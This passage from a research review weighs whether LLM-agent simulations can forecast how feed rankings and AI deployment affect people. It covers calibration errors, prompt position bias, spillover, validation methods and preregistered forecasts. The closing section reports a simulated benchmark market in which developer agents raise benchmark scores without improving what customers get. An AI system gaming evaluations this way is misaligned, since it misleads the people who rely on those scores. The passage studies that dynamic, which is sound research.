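$$\hat\Delta_{\text{sim}}-\Delta=\underbrace{(\Delta_{\text{sim}}-\Delta)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{(\hat\Delta_{\text{sim}}-\Delta_{\text{sim}})}_{\text{subsampling error}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true effect on customers, $\hat\Delta_{\text{sim}}$ is the effect among the 1,000 agents, and $\Delta_{\text{sim}}$ is the effect the simulator would give if every customer in the test had an agent. Suppose a new banner raises customers' click rate by 0.5 percentage points, a full simulation would show a rise of 3 points, and a run with 1,000 agents shows 3.4. The approximation error is 2.5 points and the subsampling error is 0.4. Adding agents would reduce only the subsampling error. The approximation error comes from the language model and from what the profile leaves out, such as the customer's mood or reason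 for visiting.

The agents predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 70% of the tests, with a standard error of 6 points, so they did better than a coin toss. They were much less useful for decisions. Hut and Masoero classified each result as launch, harmful or inconclusive, based on the probability that the effect was positive. The simulated and real classifications matched 41% of the time, with a standard error of 6 points. Random guessing would match 33% of the time, so the difference could be due to chance.

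The verdicts were poor because the simulated effects were too large. About a third of the real tests were inconclusive, but agents that react strongly to every banner make almost every test look conclusive. The average error was several times the size of a typical real effect, so a forecast of no effect for every banner would probably have been more accurate.

To correct the sizes, Hut and Masoero first simulated the period before each test, when no customer had seen the new version. They compared the agents' clicks with the customers' real clicks and used Platt scaling to fit a curve that converts one into the other. If agents click 20% of the time where customers clicked 2% of the time, the curve converts 20% to 2%, and differences between banners shrink too. They then applied the curve to the simulated test. On 16 of the tests, this calibration cut the squared error about 77-fold, excluding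 the part due to noise in the real measurements, so the typical error fell about ninefold.

Simply shrinking the predictions toward zero could produce a similarly large improvement. If the true effect is 1 and a simulation predicts 10, the squared error is 81. Predicting 0, which requires no knowledge of banners, gives a squared error of 1. Hut and Masoero don't report how a forecast of no effect would have done. Their calibration data also contain no customers who saw the new banner, so the data can show how often people click but not how they respond to a change. Showing each agent both versions did raise the share of forecasts with the correct direction, from 65% to 70%.

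Calibration would be harder for polarization, because platforms rarely have past records of how their users feel about the other party. Hut and Masoero also knew which customers had entered each test. Anyone forecasting a new test would have to predict who enters it.

### News posts in a simulated feed

Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, came closer to testing a ranking change. They used GPT-4o-mini to run 13,835 agents, each with a name, age, gender and education. At each of 20 steps, an agent received a feed of 40 real tweets and could like, comment, repost or follow. One group saw unaltered feeds. The other groups saw feeds in which either two or four posts from reliable news outlets replaced ordinary ones at random positions, two news posts appeared near the top, or two news posts appeared under the names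 of celebrities such as Taylor Swift.

The comparison was a field experiment by Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), reported in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. It ran for a month with 2,142 frequent YouTube users. In one group, a browser extension played news videos in a hidden tab, which led YouTube's algorithm to recommend more news. People in that group then watched more news.

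The YouTube users got a bigger increase in news than the agents did, so Li and colleagues divided each effect by its "dose". The dose is the increase in the news share of what people or agents were shown, and the effect is the increase in the news share of what they watched or engaged with. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if the people or agents had chosen at random.

| | YouTube users | Agents, two news posts | Agents, four news posts |
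|---|---|---|---|
| Dose (percentage points) | 11.99 | 4.93 | 9.86 |
| Effect (percentage points) | 16.29 | 6.55 | 10.98 |
| Effect divided by dose | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| The same ratio with random choices | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Li and colleagues describe the ratios as closely aligned, but an agent that engaged with posts at random would also come fairly close to the human ratio of 1.36. If news rises from 1.29% of the feed to 6.22%, its share of random engagement rises by the same 4.93 points, giving a ratio of exactly 1. The agents should therefore be judged on whether they reproduce the remaining 0.36. They almost do with two news posts, but with four their ratio is closer to 1 than to 1.36, because the third and fourth posts added only 0.9 points of engagement per point of exposure.

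The human figure is uncertain. Yu and colleagues reported a difference of 8.73 points in recommendations, which would make the human ratio about 1.87. Li and colleagues recalculated the difference as 11.99 points to measure exposure and viewing in the same way. The recalculation is reasonable, but it changes the benchmark by more than the gap between the agents and random choice.

Another group in the same field experiment could have provided a harder test. A banner reminded these people of the benefits of following the news but had no observable effect on what they watched. Agents that overreact would probably have failed to reproduce this lack of effect. Yu and colleagues also found that watching more news had no effect on affective polarization. The simulation has no measure of feelings, so it could not have predicted this result, the most important one here, even if it had forecast news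 engagement perfectly.

### Why the top of the feed matters so much to agents

Moving news up the feed had by far the largest simulated effect. Two news posts, about 5% of the feed, received 7.6% of the agents' engagement when placed at random and 40.8% when placed first and third. The 40.8% corresponds to a ratio of about 8 on the scale used in the table.

Much of this probably reflects how a language model processes a prompt. A person scrolls through a feed, but the model receives all 40 posts at once as one long text, and models tend to use some parts of a long text more than others. In the control group, agents engaged with 85% of the posts in first place and 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower. The first three positions received 70% of all engagement. News and ordinary posts did about equally well at the top, with 0.94 and 0.99 actions per post. Agents that ignored the text and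 chose posts only by position would produce much the same results, with a ratio near 1 for randomly placed news and a very large effect for news at the top.

People also favour the top positions, but less strongly. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 Americans screenshots of Reddit's popular feed and asked them to pick one to three posts they would like to read. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through the ten positions, so differences in quality cancelled out. Participants chose the top post about 1.5 times as often as the tenth. The first three positions received 35% of the choices, compared with the 30% expected if position had no influence. In the mock news experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, the top article had an advantage of about 2.2 to 1 over the tenth.

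These figures aren't fully comparable with the simulation, because Chan and colleagues required people to choose something from a short list. Somebody facing 40 posts may stop after five, which would make the drop steeper in a real feed than in their study. Even so, the agents' drop is more than a hundredfold. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. *Nudges for news recommenders* (2025) reports a field experiment in which placing environmental news prominently increased how often people selected it.

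Li and colleagues advise caution about the size of the effect and say that a better simulation would separate a post's rank from its place in the prompt. The same caution applies to their conclusion that position matters more than the number of news posts, which a team might use to decide which intervention to test on people. If the model is influenced most by the start of the prompt, upranking would have a larger simulated effect than changing the number of news posts, regardless of how people respond.

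### How strongly agents influence one another

In *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) simulated the Facebook voting experiment mentioned earlier, which covered 61 million users (Bond et al., 2012). On election day, nearly all of them saw a message with pictures of friends who had said they had voted. This message raised turnout, while a purely informational version had no detectable effect.

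The simulation had 20,000 agents, with profiles from US census data and connections from a real Twitter network. Three versions of GPT-4.1 ran the agents, with the more capable versions assigned to those with more education and more demanding jobs. Over about 30 simulated days, agents read short feeds and rated how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 4. Treated agents saw a banner above that question. The social version of the banner also listed users they followed who planned to vote. On election day, the model output whether each agent had voted.

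| | Simulation | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the social message on turnout | 3.9 points | 0.39 points |
| Indirect effect for each unit of direct effect | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| Informational message | No significant effect in three of five runs | No detectable effect |

The simulation got the order of the two messages right, but its direct effect was ten times too large. Predicting no effect from the social message would have been off by 0.39 points, while the simulation was off by about 3.5. Shirani and Bayati point out that their agents saw the message for a month rather than a day and had no distractions. They add that other get-out-the-vote campaigns have raised turnout by 1 to 10%. These explanations are plausible, but because the agents saw the message for a month, the simulation didn't test the treatment Facebook used.

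The simulation exaggerated the direct effect but underestimated spillover. Most of the extra votes in the simulation came from the treated agents rather than their contacts. In the linear-in-means model above, $r$ would be roughly 0.3 in the simulation and 0.8 on Facebook. In the earlier worked example, a full rollout would have an effect of −2.1 degrees with the simulation's value and −7.5 degrees with Facebook's. The spillover error may be more serious than the exaggerated direct effect, because forecasting full rollouts is one of the main reasons to simulate.

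Shirani and Bayati suggest that the agents influenced one another too little because they never met offline. If that is right, more realistic feeds wouldn't help. The prompt also described agents as more likely to engage with posts that appeared higher in the feed or that users they followed had engaged with, so it already contained some of the social influence that the simulation was meant to study.

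Agents can also follow a crowd too readily. In 2024, Yang and colleagues, who released the OASIS platform that Li and colleagues used, simulated an earlier experiment in which researchers gave new comments on a website an arbitrary first vote, up or down. People in the original experiment tended to correct an undeserved downvote, while agents were more likely to add to it. This is consistent with the weak spillover in the voting simulation, because an agent may react strongly to a vote count in its prompt and still pass little of its own change on to others.

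### Survey experiments

The largest body of evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show some respondents a message and compare their answers with everyone else's. To simulate one, a researcher asks a language model to answer as a person of a given age, education and party, with and without the message.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest early test, by Hewitt and colleagues (2024). Across experiments on representative samples of Americans, GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in its training data. GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters. But its predictions correlated only weakly with the results of field experiments and with differences between demographic groups.

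*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) seems to reach a more hopeful conclusion. Its system predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers with 78% accuracy. It was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are closer to political polarization than most of economics is. Well-known papers are also the most likely to be in a language model's training data, which may have raised the accuracy. The two results can both be right, because the system predicted categories of outcome, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect.

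A high correlation can hide large errors in size. Suppose two real effects are 2 and 4, and a simulation predicts 4 and 8. The predictions rise exactly in step with the real effects, but the squared errors are 4 and 16, the same as for someone who predicts zero both times. One way to detect this is to calculate

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\sum_i(\hat e_i-e_i)^2}{\sum_i e_i^2}$$

where $e_i$ is a real effect and $\hat e_i$ the prediction. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast of zero every time scores 0. The example also scores 0, but halving both predictions would raise it to 1.

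Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, made this calculation for GPT-4's predictions of 70 survey experiments, which Ashokkumar and colleagues had released. The correlation across 156 comparisons was 0.81, but the skill was only 0.10. Rescaling each experiment's predictions by a factor estimated from the other experiments raised the skill to 0.66. The predictions were therefore quite informative about which messages work better, and most of their error was in their scale.

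Shao and colleagues also counted how many predictions were reliably within 0.20 standard deviations of the human result. GPT-4's raw predictions passed in 37% of the comparisons, and a constant prediction of zero passed in 46%. GPT-4 still had some predictive value, since it passed in 16 cases where zero failed, while a simulation that ignored the message would be expected to do so in fewer than two. But a margin of 0.20 is far too wide for forecasting the effect of a ranking. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, so a simulation could predict no effect, or one several times as large, and still pass.

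Realistic answers don't guarantee accurate effects. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku to simulate a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. They compared the language models with simple regressions fitted to human data. The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large, at roughly 9 points out of 100 compared with 4 for the regressions.

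Adjusting models to give more realistic answers could increase their errors on treatment effects. When Li and Ji added answers from similar respondents to the prompt, the simulated individuals became more realistic, but errors on treatment effects grew in eight of nine cases. For climate-friendly actions, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Prompting the model to reason from a psychological theory instead reduced errors on treatment effects, but did not reliably make individual answers more realistic.

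The models also made people's beliefs and actions too consistent with each other. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated only 0.11 with action. Among simulated participants, the correlation was at least 0.39, and 0.75 with the theory-based prompt. If the same happens with politics, an agent that clicks on more posts from the other party will also report warmer feelings towards that party, whether or not real people would.

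### Do newer models still overshoot?

Most of these tests used models that are now old. The exception, a second study by Shao and colleagues in the same paper, used Claude Sonnet 5.5. It covered two experiments in which participants were told how many others supported action on climate change, one with 4,003 Americans and one with 3,361 people in 11 countries. Each simulated respondent had the background and earlier answers of a real participant.

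Shao and colleagues found no sign of overestimation, and they could rule out overestimates of the average effects larger than 0.08 standard deviations. The largest error was an underestimate of how much the information changed people's beliefs about social norms. Those beliefs changed by 0.351 standard deviations among people but by only 0.065 in Sonnet's simulation. Sonnet passed three of four tests on what people intended to do, but predicting no effect would have passed all four.

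Two experiments can't show whether newer models have stopped overshooting in general. The prompt may matter as much as the model. A simulated respondent with a long list of earlier answers may stick to them, whereas an agent with a one-line profile and a banner has little else to respond to. Agents in the older tests may also have overshot because they always read the message and the program prompted them to react immediately, while many real people scroll past.

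Dividing every forecast by the same number would not correct them all, because the errors go in different directions. Dividing by ten would correct the direct effect in the voting simulation, but it would make the spillover even weaker and Sonnet's belief change almost vanish. The factor that worked for GPT-4 came from dozens of similar experiments with known results, but few experiments have measured how rankings affect polarization.

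Some researchers therefore propose using simulations only to pick the most promising of several interventions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that the resulting orderings are less precise than they look, and that only comparisons with human data can show how much less. Feed-ranking algorithms are especially difficult to put in order. Survey experiments are easier because they include both messages that work well and messages that do nothing, whereas the five algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had effects too similar for even the field experiment to tell apart.

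### Forecasts made in advance

In all of the platform tests described here, the researchers compared their simulations with results that were already known. Besides the risk of tuning discussed earlier, the language model may reproduce the results from its training data instead of predicting them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 identified one of the two climate experiments in all 20 attempts, although it could not reproduce the published figure for public support. The Facebook voting experiment is far better known, and GPT-4.1's training data very probably included accounts of it.

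No published simulation appears to have forecast how a ranking change would affect polarization before the field result was known. Li and colleagues say that making predictions before running the human experiment would be a strong test of their method. The nearest example is Larooij and Törnberg's simulated bridging feed, which came before the matching field result but did not predict feelings.

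## What evidence would validate a simulation of a ranking change?

The most convincing evidence would be a record of accurate forecasts that researchers made before running experiments on real users. Realistic posts or a realistic follower network are much weaker evidence because they can't show how people would respond to a new feed. Still, a simulation that fails to produce them is probably a bad one.

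### Accurate enough for what?

*Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2012) defines a model as operationally valid if its outputs are accurate enough for its intended purpose across all the conditions in which it is meant to be used. A simulation that has to answer several questions, such as how a ranking affects time spent and how it affects feelings, needs a separate test for each. A model that passes under many conditions may still fail under others, and failing under one set of conditions is enough to make it invalid.

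Sargent also recommends choosing the acceptable margin of error before building the model, or very soon after starting. Otherwise, modelers may be tempted to look at the errors first and then decide that they are small enough. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested changed affective polarization by 0.011 to 0.044 standard deviations, so a useful margin for forecasting such effects is probably about 0.02 standard deviations.

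Not every simulation needs that kind of accuracy. *Simulation as Experiment* (Winecoff, Sun and colleagues, 2021) contrasts two well-known models. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a physical model of San Francisco Bay, with pumps to imitate the flow of water, to find out whether a dam would improve the city's water supply. The engineers calibrated the model with measurements from the real bay, and its results indicated that the dam would cause ecological disaster without improving the supply. Schelling's housing model hardly resembles a real city, but it only has to show that one mechanism is possible, and its simplicity helps with that.

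The engineers could use measurements from a bay without a dam to predict the effects of building one, because water obeys the same physics either way. Anyone who uses simulated users to forecast a ranking change has the same aim, but no comparable law guarantees that a rule fitted to people's behaviour on an engagement-based feed will still hold on a bridging feed.

### What researchers check at present

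*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which LLM agents interact with one another and stand in for people. It distinguishes internal from external validation. Internal validation examines the model itself, for example by changing a setting and checking that the results stay stable. External validation compares the model with something outside it, such as platform data or an expert's opinion. Either kind can be subjective, relying on someone's judgment, or objective, using a statistical comparison.

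| Validation method | Usual type | Studies using it as a main method | Studies using it as support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment by researchers, paid raters or a language model | External, subjective | 12 | 2 |
| Resemblance to a well-known social pattern | External, subjective | 14 | 6 |
| Comparison with data from people | External, objective | 12 | 4 |
| Comparison with another model, by argument | Subjective | 1 | 3 |
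| Comparison with another model, by statistics | Objective | 1 | 2 |
| Internal consistency | Internal, objective | 1 | 3 |

Some studies have more than one main method, so the main-method counts add up to more than 35. Fifteen studies relied on subjective validation alone, and in a few cases the judge was a language model. Most studies reported a single run, although the same prompts can produce different results. One person classified the studies. The search took place in March 2025, so later work may be better.

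Even the objective comparisons often tested the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg point out that matching the style of human posts does little to validate a simulation of an algorithm's effects. Matching how people share posts, form ties and respond to what they see would be more relevant. Style does matter for feeds that score the text of posts, such as Uprank Bridging, because simulated posts that are too polite would get unrealistic scores.

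Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models make validation harder than it was for rule-based agents. The models are opaque and prone to stereotypes, and they become more erratic in situations unlike their training data, which is where a forecast would be most useful.

Thorough checks are expensive too. With 100 agents, 10 interactions per agent at each step and 100 steps, one run takes 100,000 calls to the model. At mid-2025 prices, Larooij and Törnberg put the cost at $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (The paper gives half a million dollars for the larger figure, apparently by mistake.)

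The opacity of language models may matter less for forecasting than the review suggests. Larooij and Törnberg treat operational validity as evidence that a model captures real social mechanisms, whereas Sargent's definition concerns only the accuracy of the model's outputs. By that definition, an opaque simulation with a good forecasting record would be valid within the range of that record. Understanding the mechanism becomes important when a researcher wants to forecast beyond that range, for example to predict the effects of hiding follower counts with a simulation tested only on reordering posts.

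### A conclusion that depended on one line of code

Simulations without language models had similar problems. Winecoff et al. compared four simulations of filter bubbles. Chaney et al. and Mansoury et al. attributed the bubbles to the feedback loop between users and the algorithm, while Jiang et al. and Aridor et al. attributed them to users' own preferences. In Aridor et al.'s simulation, recommendations prevented some of the narrowing that would have happened without them.

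The four studies also measured narrowing in different ways and gave users different rules, so nobody could tell which difference had produced the conflicting conclusions. The simulations that Lucherini and colleagues surveyed had the same problem.

Winecoff and colleagues also rebuilt the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, in a replication project that took months. Chaney and colleagues had measured homogenization by pairing each user with a similar user and calculating how much their items overlapped. They paired users by the algorithm's current estimate of their preferences, while Winecoff and colleagues at first used true preferences, a difference of one line of code among hundreds.

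With the original pairing, every recommender made users more alike than did an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes, but with the other pairing, two common recommenders made users less alike than the ideal one did. Because both pairings are reasonable, a forecast has to specify its exact outcome measure in advance. Otherwise, the modeller can later choose whichever version agrees with the field result.

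### From realistic posts to forecasts

The following kinds of evidence run from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People find the simulated posts believable | The language model can imitate how users write | Whether agents share posts or change their minds as people do |
| The simulation reproduces a known pattern, such as a few users having most of the followers | Its rules are one possible cause of the pattern | Whether they are the actual cause |
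| The simulation matches platform data that the modeller did not use to build it | It describes that platform with its existing ranking | What a different ranking would do |
| The simulation matches effects from past experiments | Agents can respond to some changes as people did | Whether the modeller tuned it to the results or the language model remembered them |
| The simulation forecasts effects before the experiments | It can predict similar changes on similar platforms | Very different changes, full rollouts and later years |

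Believable posts are easy to produce, partly because untrained people are poor at recognizing AI-written text. According to Larooij and Törnberg, statistical comparisons often reveal clear differences that human judges miss, such as longer and more polite replies. Reproducing known patterns is not much harder. Several of the reviewed studies cite echo chambers as evidence of realism, but rule-based agents also form echo chambers under many different assumptions.

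### Matching a real forum

In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) made an unusually careful comparison of a simulation with platform data. They simulated the technology forum on Voat, a site that resembled Reddit, using an uncensored language model because agents run on models trained to be agreeable rarely quarrel. They set the number of agents, their turnover and their activity using ten 30-day samples from Voat. They then ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 simulated days each, and compared the results with a separate set of 30 periods from the real forum.

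| Measure over 30 days | Simulation | Voat | Do the 99% intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 | Yes |
| Posts that open a thread | 593 | 569 | Yes |
| Users active per day | 37.3 | 32.7 | Yes |
| Comments | 904 | 733 | No |
| Average toxicity, from 0 to 1 | 0.143 | 0.119 | No |
| Share of connected users in the network's dense core | 19.6% | 5.1% | No |

The three matches are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers had taken the population size and posting rate from Voat, so the simulation was likely to come close. The Voat intervals are also wide. The interval for opening posts runs from 495 to 642, so a simulation could be more than 10% too high and still overlap with it. Tomašević and colleagues themselves describe the overlaps as coarse agreement.

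Some of the mismatches would distort a forecast about ranking. Compared with real ones, simulated opening posts were about 3.8 times as toxic, while simulated comments were slightly less toxic. The most active 1% of users typically wrote 30% of the opening posts on Voat, but only 5% in the simulation. The simulation would therefore probably overstate the effect of demoting toxic opening posts and understate the effect of demoting very frequent posters, which one of the Bluesky feeds did. Tomašević and colleagues leave tests of other feeds to future work. Voat has closed, so nobody can run the matching experiment on its users.

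### The same fit with different forecasts

Even a perfect match with existing data can leave the effect of a new ranking undetermined. The earlier weighted-average model of influence shows why. For a person's thermometer gap, it becomes

$$y=\varphi f+(1-\varphi)\,o$$

Here $f$ is the gap that the feed alone would produce, $o$ is the gap that everything else in the person's life would produce, and $\varphi$ is again the feed's share of the influence. In an invented example, two modellers reproduce an observed gap of 40 degrees, and both assume that $f$ is 60.

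| | Feed's share $\varphi$ | Other influences $o$ | Gap now | Gap if a new ranking lowers $f$ to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 20 | 40 | 35 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 35 | 40 | 38 |

Models A and B fit the current data equally well, but A predicts that the ranking change would reduce the average gap by five degrees, and B predicts a reduction of two. A randomized experiment with the new ranking would help to choose between them. More measurements of the average gap under the current ranking would not. Comparing people who have different feeds would not settle the question either, because people partly choose their feeds.

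Language models can show the same problem in practice. *Language-Grounded Co-evolution of Opinions and Ties* (Gu, Luo and colleagues) simulated networks of about 1,000 users drawn from Twitter discussions of COVID-19 vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and from Bluesky posts about the 2024 US election. It used five language models to choose whom the users followed and unfollowed.

One of the measures was modularity, which describes how sharply a network divides into clusters. On the vaccine network, all five models had average errors between 0.026 and 0.029, compared with 0.064 for a rule-based model and 0.116 for random changes. But given identical prompts, any two models chose the same account to drop and the same account to add only about 30% of the time. Models that reproduce a network equally well might therefore respond differently to a feed that shows other accounts, though Gu and colleagues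 did not test this.

### Putting people among the agents

Researchers can also test part of a simulation by letting real people use the simulated platform. In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (Donkers and Ziegler, 2025), 122 people each spent ten minutes on a site that looked like X. Each participant was the only human among 30 LLM agents that had been discussing universal basic income. The discussion was either hostile or moderate, and 30%, 50% or 70% of the recommended content supported the policy.

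People noticed the hostility, rating the hostile discussions 4.46 for polarization on a five-point scale and the moderate ones 3.35. However, neither the tone nor the slant of the recommendations significantly changed their opinions. With only about 20 people for each combination of tone and slant, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Such a platform allows a direct test of how simulated readers respond to posts. In a companion paper, *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025), Donkers and Ziegler include curves for how far a post should shift a reader's opinion. A modeller could repeat the same ten-minute session with agents in place of the people and compare how far opinions shifted in each. If the agents' opinions moved much further than the people's, the rule for influence would be wrong, even if the posts and network were realistic.

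This is still an intermediate test. The agents had stopped posting before the participants arrived, so they could not reply to them, and the participants knew they were in an experiment. Ten minutes is also too short for the feedback between users and rankings to develop.

### Scoring predicted effects

When a simulation predicts several effects, its apparent success depends heavily on how researchers score it. The following effects of five rankings on affective polarization, in standard deviations, are invented for illustration.

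| Ranking | True effect | Prediction | Prediction divided by five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.20 | −0.040 |
| 2 | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.030 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.020 |
| 4 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.024 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.004 |

The simulation puts the rankings in the right order, apart from ties. Its only mistake about direction is to predict a slight benefit from ranking 5, which does nothing. A researcher who reported only the signs and the order could call it a success. The root-mean-square error also takes account of size:

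$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-e_i)^2}$$

Here $p_i$ is the prediction for ranking $i$ and $e_i$ is the true effect. The simulation's error is 0.104, almost four times the error of 0.028 from forecasting zero for every ranking.

Dividing the predictions by five reduces the error to about 0.005, but this is impressive only if the researchers took the divisor from other experiments. Five is close to the best possible divisor for these five rankings, and anyone who can see the true effects can find it. If the researchers had divided by two, based on earlier experiments, the error would have been 0.039, still worse than predicting zero.

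### When the field results are noisy

In practice, nobody knows the true effects. A field experiment produces an estimate, $\hat e$, with an error of its own. On average, the noise in the estimate adds to the squared error of any forecast made without seeing it:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-\hat e)^2\big]=(p-e)^2+SE^2$$

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the standard error ($SE$) of a single ranking's estimated effect was about 0.018 standard deviations, judging by the effect size needed for statistical significance. Even a perfect simulation would therefore appear to be wrong by about that much. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the average $SE^2$ from the simulation's average squared error.

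The correction removes the bias, but chance still affects the score. If the estimates of the five invented effects were as noisy as these and their errors were independent, the rescaled simulation would score better than a forecast of zero about 97% of the time, but the difference would be statistically significant in slightly less than half of cases.

A forecast that gives every ranking the average true effect, −0.024, is harder to beat. Its true error is 0.015, three times that of the rescaled simulation, but it would still score better than the simulation by chance about 15% of the time. When effects are near 0.03 standard deviations, experiments of this size can detect that a simulation is wrong by 0.1, but they can't reliably distinguish a good simulation from a very good one.

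Confirming that a forecast is within 0.02 of the true effect is even harder. The 95% interval for one ranking extended about 0.035 on either side of the estimate. Even if the forecast matched the estimate exactly, the experiment would need roughly three times as many participants to rule out an error larger than 0.02.

Noisy data can also make a bad simulation look acceptable. Sargent distinguishes the risk of rejecting a valid model from the risk of accepting an invalid one, and considers it extremely important to keep the second risk small. If researchers presume a simulation is valid until the data contradict it, a small experiment will fail to contradict almost any forecast of a modest effect. It is safer to require evidence that the error is within the margin.

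### Baselines, models and memory

A simulation should beat forecasts that need no realistic simulated people, such as predicting no effect, predicting the average effect of earlier rankings or, for engagement, letting agents choose posts at random. In a study by Gu and colleagues, simulations could predict users' positions on an issue with 80–90% accuracy just by assuming that nobody changed position. Among the users who did change, the language models were right 34–46% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On the Bluesky network, random changes reproduced the typical distance between users better than any of the five language models.

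Researchers should also repeat each forecast with several language models and differently worded prompts, and publish all the results. *Simulation as Experiment* shows how much the results can depend on a minor choice, and *LLMs as behavioral study participants* (2025), a blog post on the same kind of research, warns of "lots of room for overinterpreting noise". If 15 versions of a simulation predict effects from −0.01 to −0.20, researchers should report that whole range as the forecast. A field result of −0.04 would not validate the simulation just because one version had predicted it.

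The model may also be recalling its training data, which Larooij and Törnberg warn can look like a social process emerging among the agents. Researchers can test whether the model can identify an experiment, but a model that can't may still have learned the results. Researchers can also change identifying details. In one of the 35 reviewed studies, Hua and colleagues simulated wars between anonymous countries, then revealed which countries they were to see how the outcome changed.

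The clearest way to rule out memorization is to use a model whose training data end before anyone reported the field result. Stray and colleagues published their results in March 2026, so a model with later training data may have memorized them. Researchers could still use an older model, as long as they didn't adjust its prompts until its answers matched the results.

### Registering a forecast

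The simplest way to keep a simulation from reproducing memorized results or being tuned to match them is to publish its forecast before the field results exist. The forecast should specify the ranking, the platform, the users, the share of them who get the new feed, the duration and the exact survey questions. It should also state the scoring rule, the baselines for comparison and how large an error would count as failure. The simulation must use the same conditions as the experiment.

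Someone other than the modellers should do the scoring. Sargent recommends an independent team when a decision carries high risks or needs public acceptance, and a ranking change that could affect the politics of millions of people seems to meet both conditions. He prefers that the team start while the model is still in development, because a full evaluation afterwards is slow and expensive.

Platforms could build a forecasting record for clicks and time spent quickly from their routine A/B tests. A record for affective polarization would take much longer, because it would need a series of field experiments at least as large as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

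## Can sandboxes of language-model agents forecast the effects of deploying AI?

Sandboxes of language-model agents mostly cannot yet forecast how deploying AI will affect people. In the few tests that compared simulated users with real users of AI systems, the simulations were misleading about how well the systems worked, and in one medical study they got the direction of the effect wrong. Sandboxes have done better at forecasting how a new model will behave, and they can reveal some problems before they harm anyone.

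### What the proposals simulate

*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) traces language-model sandboxes back to the "social simulacra" of Park and colleagues (2022). In that work, a language model writes thousands of interactions for a planned online community so that the community's designers can spot flaws before launch. Researchers have since proposed using sandboxes to forecast the effects of AI itself.

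*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulates how chatbots might shift opinion in groups. A language model plays each person, rating a controversial statement on a five-point scale and giving a short reason. In each of seven further rounds, the model receives a contact's view and, in some runs, a chatbot's view, then answers again. Across 50,000 discussions, a chatbot that took sides had more influence if it knew the user's profile, and a neutral chatbot had more influence in like-minded groups. Grisold and Schneider offer these results as hypotheses for later studies.

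The largest proposal, *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), represents 151 million American workers as agents and matches their skills against more than 13,000 AI tools. State governments are meant to use the sandbox to compare training programmes and other investments before paying for them. People from the North Carolina General Assembly and Utah's Office of AI Policy co-wrote the paper, and Fortune (2025) reported that Tennessee, North Carolina and Utah had begun using the sandbox.

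Chopra and colleagues' published result is a measure of exposure. They found that AI tools could technically perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages. They say this doesn't predict job losses, and they leave simulations of adoption to future work. Losses could be much smaller than exposure. If 30% of employers adopted the tools and a quarter of the exposed work then disappeared, the loss would be 0.9% of wages. If 60% adopted them and half the exposed work disappeared, it would be 3.5%. A forecast therefore needs both the adoption rate and the share of exposed work that disappears, and the index includes neither. As a check, Chopra and colleagues found that their measure of similarity between occupations captured 85% of common career moves. That supports their map of skills, but it doesn't show what a training programme would achieve.

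### A simulated market for AI models

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated the market around benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. They asked whether an evaluator should publish a benchmark's questions and scoring weights or keep them private, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test.

In one sandbox, language models make monthly decisions for six developers, four kinds of funder and a regulator, while the media and 51 groups of customers follow fixed rules. The main outcome is the gap between scores on a benchmark and the satisfaction of customers whose needs match that benchmark. Over 40 simulated months, making every benchmark private narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. One of those three was a clinical benchmark that mainly tests knowledge. Its private version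 gave more weight to general reasoning, in which the simulated developers had invested heavily, so scores rose without customers getting a better product.

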